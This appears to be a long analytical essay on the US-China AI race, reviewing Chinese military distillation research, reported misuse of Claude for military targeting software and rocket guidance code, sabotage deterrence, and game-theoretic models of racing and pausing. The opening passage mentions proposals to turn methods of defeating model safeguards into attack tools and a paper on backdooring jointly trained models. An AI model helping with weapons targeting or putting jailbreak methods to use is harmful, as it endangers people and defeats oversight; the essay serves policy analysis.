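Cheung, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, reviewed dozens of Chinese papers on distillation from 2024 to 2026 and found that many of the researchers worked for the armed forces or the defence industry. Members of one unit, possibly part of the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based missiles, trained small models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. These models summarised computer code almost as well as GPT-3.5. Researchers at the army's engineering university proposed using distillation to turn methods of defeating a model's safeguards into small, fast attack tools.

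The papers show that military researchers want to learn from American models, but they are weak evidence that frontier models have made China's forces stronger. Summarising code is a routine office task, and GPT-3.5 was old by the time the paper appeared. Cheung points out that publication is slow, so the papers give a minimum estimate of what China can do now. Some are only loosely relevant. Judging by its title, one that he presents as a way to hide distillation is about planting a backdoor in a model that several parties train together. Three of his footnotes also appear to be in the wrong order, so readers have to match them to the papers themselves.

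Anthropic has reported more recent cases. A user with links to China's Academy of Military Sciences had Claude build software that ranks an enemy's radars, missile sites and command posts as targets and assigns aircraft to jam them. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and Patriot missile batteries. Another user produced a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system, apparently for the Chinese navy.

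In both cases Claude saved specialists time on software and documents, though the Taiwan project also used a model on the user's internal network. Anthropic does not report that anyone put either system into service. A group that has the software can still be far from having a working weapon. A weapons group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance code for a rocket, test-fired the rocket, and returned to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong.

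Anthropic's policy paper claims that a government could deploy a new capability, such as better control of drone swarms, within weeks. If so, a lead of even a few months would matter in a war. But this is a forecast, and the documented government conduct is mostly planning, procurement and software development with models below the frontier.

American agencies use AI for war and surveillance too. The Pentagon's Project Maven has applied AI to drone footage since 2017. The National Security Agency didn't need anything like a modern language model to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, which it did for years before Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. Cheung notes that OpenAI allows national security and intelligence uses only with its approval.

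Threat reports from American companies give a lopsided picture of who misuses AI. A Chinese official breaks Anthropic's rules just by using Claude, while an American agency with a contract is an ordinary customer, and nothing it does within that contract would appear as misuse. The reports are therefore not evidence that the American government behaves better. An American lead also does nothing to restrain that government.

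### The dangers of dominance

Anthropic hopes that an "overwhelming" American advantage would deter aggression and give the United States leverage over China. Critics think the same advantage could tempt the leading country to coerce others, frighten its rival into striking first, and give whoever controls the leading system too much power at home.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, respond to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that the United States should race ahead, use part of its lead to work on safety and then negotiate from strength. They object that this plan assumes China would wait quietly meanwhile. They say the United States would then have to frighten China into accepting its terms, or disarm China and overthrow its government with tolerable losses. They add that an American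 monopoly on advanced AI could empower a dictator inside the United States.

China might strike first to stop the United States from developing superintelligence, though this is not necessarily likely. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. AI capability is also harder to assess than a missile arsenal, so each side could misjudge who is stronger. Taiwan makes a crisis more likely because it produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips and China claims the island.

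Chinese officials already describe American models as a threat. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he did not claim anyone had used either model against China. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes the same fear in private, a few weeks before Xi's meeting with Trump. According to MacCarthy, the authorities have also told Chinese users to uninstall Anthropic's models, saying that security flaws let the United States monitor them.

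These statements show that the American lead worries Beijing, but not that it has made an attack more likely. So far the visible responses are warnings and restrictions on software. There is slightly more evidence for the fear of concentrated power. American officials already limit who may use certain models, and MacCarthy argues that other countries now know they could lose access overnight. This gives the United States real power over customers and allies, though far less than world domination. No country has yet had an AI lead large enough to coerce a nuclear-armed rival, so any claim about whether such dominance would deter or provoke is a forecast.

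### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rivals might not let a leader get that far. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It would work as follows:

1. A state sees a rival close to building superintelligence. It fears that the rival will either dominate it or lose control of the system.
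2. It threatens to disable the project, at first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks and in the last resort by bombing data centres.
3. The rival knows that its project is vulnerable, so it avoids the most threatening kinds of development. The same threat restrains the first state.

The authors say they are describing incentives that states already have, not calling for attacks. They think careful management could make the arrangement stable. The alternative they fear is "global Russian roulette", a race in which officials accept a large risk of losing control because falling behind seems worse.

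States do sabotage dangerous programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyberattacks on North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. But these were campaigns by one side against another, so they are poor evidence that mutual threats would keep the peace. Sabotage also did not stop North Korea from building a bomb. The same work says that stability would require each side to see what the other is doing and to be able to sabotage it.

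Critics doubt both that threats of sabotage would work and that they would be stable. In "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work", which Rendall and colleagues cite, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that cyberattacks might not stop a determined project and that a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres may not be believable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that mutual deterrence, unlike a race, would slow both sides down, but they worry about escalation. If AI projects became very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and they consider that dangerously unstable.

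With a long lead, the United States could use models that find software flaws to protect its own data centres and break into Chinese ones. China would then lose its options for covert sabotage while the United States kept its own. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months partly because it would make American networks more secure. If the threat of sabotage restrains both sides, that added security would weaken the restraint on the United States.

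## What models of a race say about restraint

Whether the United States or China gains by holding back depends on how the other responds. Axios compared the AI laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma, and people who reject unilateral restraint usually assume that the two countries are in one too. Game theory can show when that assumption holds, which depends on how large the danger is and who suffers from it.

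### One table, three games

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give a formula that can fill in the standard table. Two equally capable countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. Building it first and safely is worth 1, and watching the rival do so is worth nothing. A country that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, which costs both countries an amount C. Racing against a rival that holds back raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. Its expected payoffs are then:

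| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 0.500 | 0.182 − 0.123C |
| **Country races** | 0.695 − 0.123C | 0.425 − 0.150C |

As C rises, the same table becomes three different games.

| C | Both hold back | Country races alone | Both race | Country holds back alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.31 | Two stable outcomes |
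| 12 | 0.50 | −0.78 | −1.38 | −1.29 | Holding back is always best |

When C is 1, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0.28 each, although they would get 0.50 each if both held back. When C is 4, a country does best by copying its rival, so mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable once the two sides expect them. When C is 12, a country does better by holding back even if its rival races, though the margin in that case is small (−1.29 against −1.38). The first pattern changes to the second at a C of about 1.6, and the second to the third at about 8.9.

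Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the real contest is the middle kind, which they call a trust dilemma. People want to race because they expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that this same expectation makes a race extremely dangerous, since it could lead to a great-power war or a loss of control, so two governments that care about survival should prefer to cooperate. That follows if both governments believe in the danger. The table only shows what they should do for a given C, which nobody can measure.

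### Why close races are careless

The table offers only two choices, but developers can also cut their precautions a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI works as intended with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for a team as a disaster.

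Suppose team A has a capability of 1.2 and team B has 0.9. If both take every precaution, A wins. But B can overtake A by lowering its safety level to 0.6, so A has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead. When both know the gap between them, which is 0.3 here, A settles on

s = gap / e.

With enmity at its maximum, A's safety level is 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. B could then catch up only by taking no precautions, which would make its victory worthless. If enmity were 0.5, A could raise its safety level to 0.6.

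The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know about each other. The table shows that chance for μ = 2, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

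A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has no reason to think it is behind, so it is reluctant to take risks. A team that knows it is weak will skimp on precautions, and if everyone knows everyone's capability, any two teams that are close in capability will do the same. Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than precautions. A weak team then seldom wins against many others, so the winner is more likely to be a strong team that took precautions.

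Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about competitors through a different argument. In their model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of those resources into speed and less into safety. In a large enough market, they race even though reaching human-level AI has a negative expected value for them.

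On this account, the present situation is bad, because American and Chinese developers are about five months apart and can see each other's scores. But Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, so in their model even a tiny cut in safety can decide the race.

### Uncertainty about the rival

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption and apply the model to states. If one state's score is *d* higher than the other's, it wins with probability

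P = 1 / (1 + e^(−md)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1 and 88 per cent of the time if *m* is 10. Cutting corners is therefore much more tempting in a decisive race, and the danger usually rises with *m*.

This changes the result about information. In their main example, with high enmity, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when *m* is above 6. Below that, openness is safer, because a state that knows it is far behind stops gambling. They suggest that races become more decisive as a technology nears completion. If so, openness helps early on and may do harm near the end.

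Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as their example of harmful secrecy. Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated the Soviet arsenal and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik illustrates the opposite danger, because a close rival's public demonstration made Washington speed up its own satellite programme. They chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it. The missile case also involved a false belief about who was ahead, which better information would have corrected in almost any model.

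Two of their extensions bear on the argument about China. In one, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, so each side benefits less from its own caution and takes less care. In the other, autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do, and a democracy chooses less safety when facing an autocracy than when facing another democracy. By this logic, Amodei's fear that Chinese projects will be careless could make American ones more careless.

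According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, modelling by Stafford and co-authors found that a wider gap between leader and laggard lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

### Pacing against a safety threshold

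In the payoff table, and in the models by Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side decides only once. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change their speed at any time, which comes closer to what Amodei proposes. Their model, published in September, works as follows:

1. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its progress so far.
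2. A safety threshold, which stands for alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A firm that races will therefore always outrun it eventually.
3. The danger depends on D, the distance of the more capable firm above the threshold. If D is zero or less, there is no risk. Above that, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard (its likelihood per unit of time) grows with D or at least never falls.
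4. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. Until then, a firm with capability A₁ and a rival with capability A₂ earns profits at the rate e^(αA₁ − βA₂), so its own progress raises its profits and the rival's progress lowers them.

Pacing means moving at speed *g*, exactly along the threshold. Whether the firms pace or race depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the threshold onwards. The last column uses α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

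| Hazard | Stable outcomes | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Low: below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | below 0.5 |
| Middle | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| High: above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | above 1 |

The lower limit is the extra growth in profits that each firm gets if both race instead of pacing. When the hazard is below that limit, both firms are better off racing. This is not a prisoner's dilemma, because neither firm wants the other to agree to slow down. The public might want them to, but the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society.

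The upper limit is what a firm gives up by pacing while its rival races. It is higher than the lower limit because the rival does not slow down in return. Between the two limits, both firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. This resembles the payoff table when C is 4.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, racing brings less extra growth and the limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A constant hazard of 0.45, which was too low for pacing when *g* was 0.5, would then be high enough to rule out racing. Patient firms also find pacing easier to sustain because they give more weight to profits that a disaster would destroy.

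**Why a leader may pause alone.** In this model, only the leading firm's capability creates danger, so a leader that pauses lets the safety threshold catch up even if the follower keeps racing. The follower adds no risk until it draws level, and it has a strong incentive to hurry. The leader gives up its lead by pausing, and it will do so only if the threshold is not too far behind, because a long wait sacrifices too much growth and leaves the firm exposed to the risks of its existing AI model.

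Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the middle region, with a hazard of 0.9. The leader is on the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower has 0.10. The leader's payoff from racing immediately is 0.345. If it paces until the follower catches up and the follower then races on, its payoff is 0.340. The same formulas give 0.370 if the follower joins it in pacing. Failed restraint therefore lowers the leader's payoff by 1.5 per cent, while successful restraint raises it by 7 per cent. On these numbers, restraint is worth trying if the chance that the follower will cooperate is more than about one in six.

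If firms keep their newest models to themselves for a time *L* before releasing them, a firm that breaks an agreement to pace can race unnoticed and build a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*). If *g* is 0.5 and models stay hidden for six months, the cheating firm gains the equivalent of three months' work at full speed before its rival can react. The rival may then race too, but that does not close the gap.

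In the middle region, pacing therefore survives only if the lag is short enough. In the same example, with a constant hazard, the longest lag at which pacing survives is 0.09 when the hazard is 0.6 and 0.61 when it is 0.9, in the model's arbitrary units of time. Pacing can survive more secrecy when the technology is more dangerous, because cheating puts the cheat at greater risk. Above the upper limit, firms pace at any lag.

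Delaying a model's release gives defenders more time, but it also makes the company's progress harder for rivals to see, which weakens an agreement on pace. The first step in Amodei's plan is to place outside evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators could solve the problem by reporting on models before release.

A delay in noticing that a rival has stopped is even more dangerous in the two economists' earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where a firm that stops can never start again. If the delay is too long, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. When each firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be a fanatic who never stops, every stable outcome ends in disaster. When the firms have moderate trust in each other, stopping immediately and racing to ruin are both stable outcomes.

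Both papers are about firms that maximise profits, and suggest only in footnotes that the results might apply to the United States and China. A government also cares about military power, and its leaders may give less weight to what happens after the next election. The September model assumes that both firms have the same top speed, but Chinese developers have far fewer chips. It also assumes that the follower progresses without the leader's help. If Chinese developers depend on American models, they would slow down somewhat when American developers did, and the United States would lose less of its lead by pausing than the model implies.

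### The self-interest case for a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues go further and argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each state's own interest. They expect governments to see more and more harm in losing control, until that perceived harm, C, passes the limits in the payoff table.

Those limits depend heavily on the assumptions. If losing to a safe rival is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, they fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. A lead also changes the result. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both sides follow the same policy, it does best to hold back once C is above about 1.4, whatever the follower does. The follower still races until C reaches about 3.6, because it might overtake a cautious leader. Above that, both hold back. This supports Amodei's view that a leader has room for some caution, but it also shows that a follower may exploit that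 caution when C is only moderately high.

The 15 per cent risk matters just as much. Suppose a government believes that racing brings the same gain in speed with only a 1 per cent risk. C would have to exceed 38 for mutual restraint to be stable, and 171 for holding back alone to make sense. Two governments could therefore agree that losing control would be a catastrophe and still disagree about whether to race.

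Another problem is that what the paper calls a moratorium is closer to careful development than to a ban. When both countries hold back in the model, one of them still builds superintelligence, and taking care removes all the risk. If some risk remained, or if neither country ever got the benefits, mutual restraint would be worth less than 0.50.

The paper's evidence that governments are taking the danger more seriously is mainly open letters, polls of Americans, and the summits and safety institutes of 2023 and 2024. But in September 2026 Trump was calling efforts to slow AI part of a conspiracy. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Its mathematics still refutes the claim that racing is always in a state's interest, but its prediction that governments are moving towards a moratorium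 is much less well supported.

### When the harm falls on one side

All these models mainly concern accidents that hurt everyone, including whoever causes them, so restraint becomes more attractive as the danger grows. Misuse can work differently, since a government that uses AI to attack its rival may suffer little harm itself.

To see the effect, change one assumption in the payoff table, so that the harm from a country's system falls only on the other country. When C is 12, the payoffs become:

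| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 0.50 | −1.29 |
| **Country races** | 0.70 | −0.48 |

Racing is now the best choice whatever the rival does, and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma however large C becomes. If the rival races, a greater danger strengthens the case for racing, because holding back makes the rival more likely to win and do the harm. With these numbers, no level of danger could make one-sided restraint worthwhile unless a country bears at least 64 per cent of the harm its own system causes.

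People who fear an accident and people who fear misuse by Beijing can both reason correctly and reach opposite conclusions. Fear of an accident raises C. Fear of what a victorious rival would do raises the value of winning (enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues) and makes both sides less careful. Bessent's distinction between good guys and bad guys is a claim about enmity. It may be accurate, but a government that acts on it accepts a greater risk of accidents.

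Criminals can use either country's models against victims in both, so both governments have some reason to cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a model of the race to include misuse and the spread of dangerous systems, and finds that such risks could create the conditions for cooperation. China's commerce ministry has already cited malicious code in the hands of non-state actors as a reason for its proposed export controls.

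The assumption that only the leader creates danger is wrong for criminal misuse, because a weaker model with open weights can do more damage than a stronger one behind safeguards. An American pause would therefore not stop the danger from growing while Chinese developers continued to publish open weights. But many safeguards against criminals, such as checking who gets access to a model, barely slow research, so a country can adopt them without falling behind, whatever its rival does.

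## What would happen if the United States slowed down alone

Slowing down alone would use up part of the American lead. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, thinks the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours, *China’s AI runs on American chips*, 2026).

A one-month delay in American AI development would shorten the US lead by a full month only if Chinese developers kept up their pace. *America First*, an essay from August 2026, argues that developers who depend on American models would not necessarily take the lead if those models improved more slowly.

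### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this idea into a formula. In the model, the follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount *a* each month, and learning from the leader closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month. A leader that stops completely then stays ahead for

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

months. Here *u* equals δ × gap / *a*. It is the ratio, on the day the leader stops, between what the follower gains from the leader and what it achieves by itself.

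One unit is a month of American progress at full speed. A follower that is six months behind and keeping pace has a gap of 6 units and gains 1 unit a month. If *u* is 3.9, about 0.8 of each unit comes from the leader and 0.2 from the follower's own research, so δ is 0.8 / 6, or about 0.133. The catch-up time is ln(4.9) / 0.133, or about 12 months.

Catching up takes the follower twice as long as the initial lag, because it has less and less to learn from a leader that has stopped. The follower gains 1 unit in the first month, 0.6 a month when the gap has shrunk to 3 units, and little more than 0.2 a month just before it draws level.

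Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and chose *u* to fit them, so the formula does not show that the real American lead would last a year. However, the blogger scaling01 projected a similar figure, about 11 months, from test scores, and the Institute for Progress's compute figures imply 13 months.

The estimated time is shorter if Chinese developers depend less on American ones. The table shows Gan's results for a follower that is always six months behind. They come from a fuller simulation in which research speeds up over time. The third column follows from Gan's assumption that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research.

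| Share of follower's progress that comes from the leader | Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Compute advantage this implies | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 58 times | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 14 times | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 6 times | 7.6 months |
| none | 0.71 | 2 times | 6.0 months |

Gan's main case, in the top row, gives the leader 58 times the follower's compute. Nobody puts the American advantage in usable compute near that figure, so the follower looks too weak to represent China. The Institute for Progress's estimate of 16 times is close to the second row, which makes that row's nine months a better estimate than the top row's 12.

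### How slowly the leader can go

A leader that slows down keeps its lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, *a*. In the example with *u* = 3.9, *a* is 0.2 units a month, a fifth of full speed. If the leader's speed is ν, the gap settles at (ν − *a*) / δ. When ν is below *a*, this value is negative, so the follower eventually passes the leader unless the leader finishes first.

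If the United States slowed to half speed, its lead over China would shrink from 6 units to 3 within a year and settle at about 2.2. If an accident then forced it to stop altogether, it would stay ahead for about 8 months instead of 12.

In Gan's simulation, a leader at full speed spends half its compute on making models more capable. It could cut that share to 0.86 per cent and the follower would never overtake it, but at 0.5 per cent the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. This minimum is so low because the follower is so weak. With a 16-fold compute advantage, the minimum under the same formula is about 3 per cent.

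### What a pause does to the danger

The simulation starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. "Catastrophe" means a catastrophic failure or a loss of control, so the results do not cover misuse. The chance of catastrophe rises with a model's capability and the speed of development, and falls as safety research accumulates.

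The table shows the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country, if China races throughout.

| American policy | If the first country to finish ends the danger | If the other project carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, research compute moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute serving customers | 71% | 96% |
| Full speed, 25% of compute on safety | 57% | 99% |
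| 5% of compute on research, 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Only older models may help with research | 87% | 97% |
| Cap on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

Most of the benefit of the best pause comes from the safety research developers do during it. A pause without that research lowers the risk only from 80 to 71 per cent. Spending more on safety without slowing down lowers the risk to 57 per cent and does not reduce the lead, although customers get less compute.

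The last two policies are worse than racing. Without a foreign rival, they would lower the American project's own risk from 75 per cent to 68 and 65 per cent respectively. But they slow development mainly near the end, when models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up. Under the risk cap, the chance of a catastrophe starting in the follower's project rises from 13 to 47 per cent.

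This is a problem for some real proposals. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. They also described a cap on risk as their best guess at the ideal system. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days is a milder form of the age limit. Gan's better result, 41 per cent, comes from limits that match another proposal by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, which reserves 70 per cent of compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety. By December, Lifland also preferred limits on research compute to rules that block a model until its safety catches up.

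These percentages come from a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. The 75 per cent risk for a single racing country is the AI Futures Project's judgement, which Gan treats as the top of a range. If the dangerous period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the risk of catastrophe is 87 per cent in a race and still 49 per cent with the best pause. Gan says the exercise does not prove that one policy is always better than another. Claude helped derive the algebra and wrote the code, and only Gan checked the output, so it would be worth having someone else repeat the work.

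The figure of 29 per cent depends even more on the assumption that the first country to build the most advanced AI also ends the danger from the other country's project, "for example through a defensive intervention". The United States would have to stop or neutralise the Chinese project, and critics fear that this kind of dominance could start a war. If the United States did not do this, the pause would lower the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent.

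If the United States pauses alone, a safer Chinese project would greatly reduce the risk. The risk falls from 94 to 62 per cent if China's project learns as much about safety as a normal American project, and to 47 per cent if Chinese developers instead adopt half of American safety progress. The United States could encourage them to adopt it even without an agreement. Lifland and colleagues want companies to publish the code and results from the compute they set aside for safety, mainly to stop them from using that compute for other purposes, but publication would also let Chinese developers copy the safety work.

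### Limiting inputs or delaying release

In December 2026 ChinaTalk examined two policies that it considers more politically realistic than a complete halt. It assumes that China is six to seven months behind, and estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not benefit from following American ones. The author personally adds two months to the current lead to allow for the time American companies keep their best models in-house.

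ChinaTalk concludes that if the United States alone limited the inputs to AI development, it would lose a sizeable part of its lead, but probably not all of it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes one such limit, a 15 per cent cap on the share of a company's compute used to make models more capable. In the paper's illustration, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for this purpose.

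This is a bit more than a fourfold cut. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the rate that fits the Institute for Progress's figures, the cut would set American developers back about seven months. A lead of eight or nine months would shrink to one or two. With fivefold growth, the setback would be nearly 11 months, enough to erase the lead. Larsen and Dean themselves expect a cap that starts in January 2027 to delay the "intelligence explosion", the point where AI research starts to accelerate itself, by about a year.

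A cap this tight keeps the United States ahead only if Chinese developers slow down as well. ChinaTalk has reason to expect that they would, because it believes they gain a lot from American work, but its conclusion is more likely to hold for a looser cap.

**Delaying release.** ChinaTalk is more confident that the true gap would hold in this case, and thinks it might even widen. The publicly visible gap would shrink at first. If American companies delayed every release by six months, a Chinese lag of six or seven months would almost disappear from the usual charts, even though the American companies' internal models would be as far ahead as before. Politicians who judge the race by public scores could easily conclude that the policy had failed.

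A delay also leaves the other forms of fast following possible, including theft. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that a lead is an illusion if another state can steal it overnight. He proposes using some of the time gained by pacing to secure the companies against spies.

American companies would lose revenue under either policy. ChinaTalk doubts that much of it would go to Chinese rivals, whose current revenue is small. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

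Some forms of restraint cost less than slowing down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) discusses rules that require companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models can hack infrastructure or help build biological weapons. These rules cost little compared with a training run, and the case for them doesn't depend on Gan's model.

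### Reasons the follower might not slow down

Parrack is even more optimistic than ChinaTalk, arguing that the real American advantage is compute rather than a few months of research. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast once the two have equally good models. The American company could therefore give up some of its lead, match Chinese research speed with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety. Even if Chinese models were as good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers.

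All of this assumes that the follower goes on much as before, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

Chinese developers may find new sources of progress if an American slowdown leaves them with less to imitate. According to AI Under Heaven, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it moved from imitation to originality. The October article in Hindustan Times, which compares Chinese developers to a water-skier behind a speedboat, warns that American companies may regret cutting the rope if their rivals then find their own way to the frontier. Some Chinese developers may already be less dependent on American ones than the estimates suggest. VOA reports that Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to its own changes to the model's architecture.

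Gan's model leaves this out because it fixes the follower's research programme in advance, but the formula gives an idea of the size of the effect. If Chinese developers doubled the speed of their own research on the day the United States stopped, *u* would halve and the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about eight. That would be a serious loss, but most of the catch-up time would remain. ByteDance fell behind when it stopped distilling other companies' models, which suggests that the change would set Chinese developers back at first.

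Chinese access to more chips could have a similar effect. Washington could license chip rentals generously, Beijing could allow H200 imports, or Huawei's chips could turn out to be good enough for long training runs. In Gan's table, reducing the American compute advantage from 14 times to six shortens the catch-up time from 9.1 months to 7.6. Beijing could also pool the country's chips in one project, an objection Parrack also discusses. Policy can also lengthen the catch-up time. In Gan's main case, halving what the follower learns from the leader lengthens it from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

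The objection that worries people most is that a brief loss of the lead could become permanent. Once AI does much of the research on its successors, the leading country may widen its lead. Anthropic thinks that prompt action could "lock in" an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and by the same logic China could lock in its own. In Gan's scenario, a country at full speed needs about 15 months for the first half of the capability scale and three for the second, so near the end a three-month lag equals half the scale.

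In that scenario, the leader can regain a lost lead. If it waits for 36 months while the follower races on, the follower passes it, but the leader restarts and still finishes first, in month 39.6. The leader's compute keeps growing during the wait, and the follower, once ahead, has nobody to learn from. Someone in Washington could fairly object that this result is unreliable because it depends on the follower having a fifty-eighth of the leader's compute. Gan also notes that even a temporary lead may be valuable if a country can use it before the other catches up.

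There is no sign that Beijing would voluntarily slow down too. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* (2026), the analyst Kendra Schaefer says China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Any Chinese slowdown would have to come from a lack of chips or of models to learn from.

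In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues do not endorse a slowdown for now, as they are not certain that its benefits outweigh the downsides. They would first extend the US lead over China to gain more time for managing the risks. They would also prepare thresholds for moving companies' resources away from the riskiest research.

### Does extra speed buy a lasting lead?

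The counterpart to the argument against restraint is that dropping safety rules makes a country safer by keeping it ahead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes three promises behind it: that the lead will last, that deregulation speeds up innovation, and that the country ends up more secure.

On the first promise, Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. This is weak evidence, because such a percentage gap can shrink while the lag in months stays the same.

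Gan's formula supports Abiri's conclusion better than the percentages do. Suppose deregulation made American developers permanently 10 per cent faster. A follower that gets four-fifths of its progress from them would speed up too, and the American lead would grow only from six months to about 6.1. If Chinese developers worked entirely on their own, however, the same 10 per cent would add more than a month to the lead every year. Abiri's point about durable leads therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that Chinese developers rely on American progress.

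The second promise is harder to judge. Abiri reports that companies find clear rules helpful and that uncertain liability holds them back, and he argues that environmental standards created Tesla and BYD. But those standards gave buyers a reason to want a different kind of car, while a cap on research compute gives buyers no similar reason to want a different kind of AI. Abiri is defending regulation rather than a halt, and his argument works for disclosure and testing rules.

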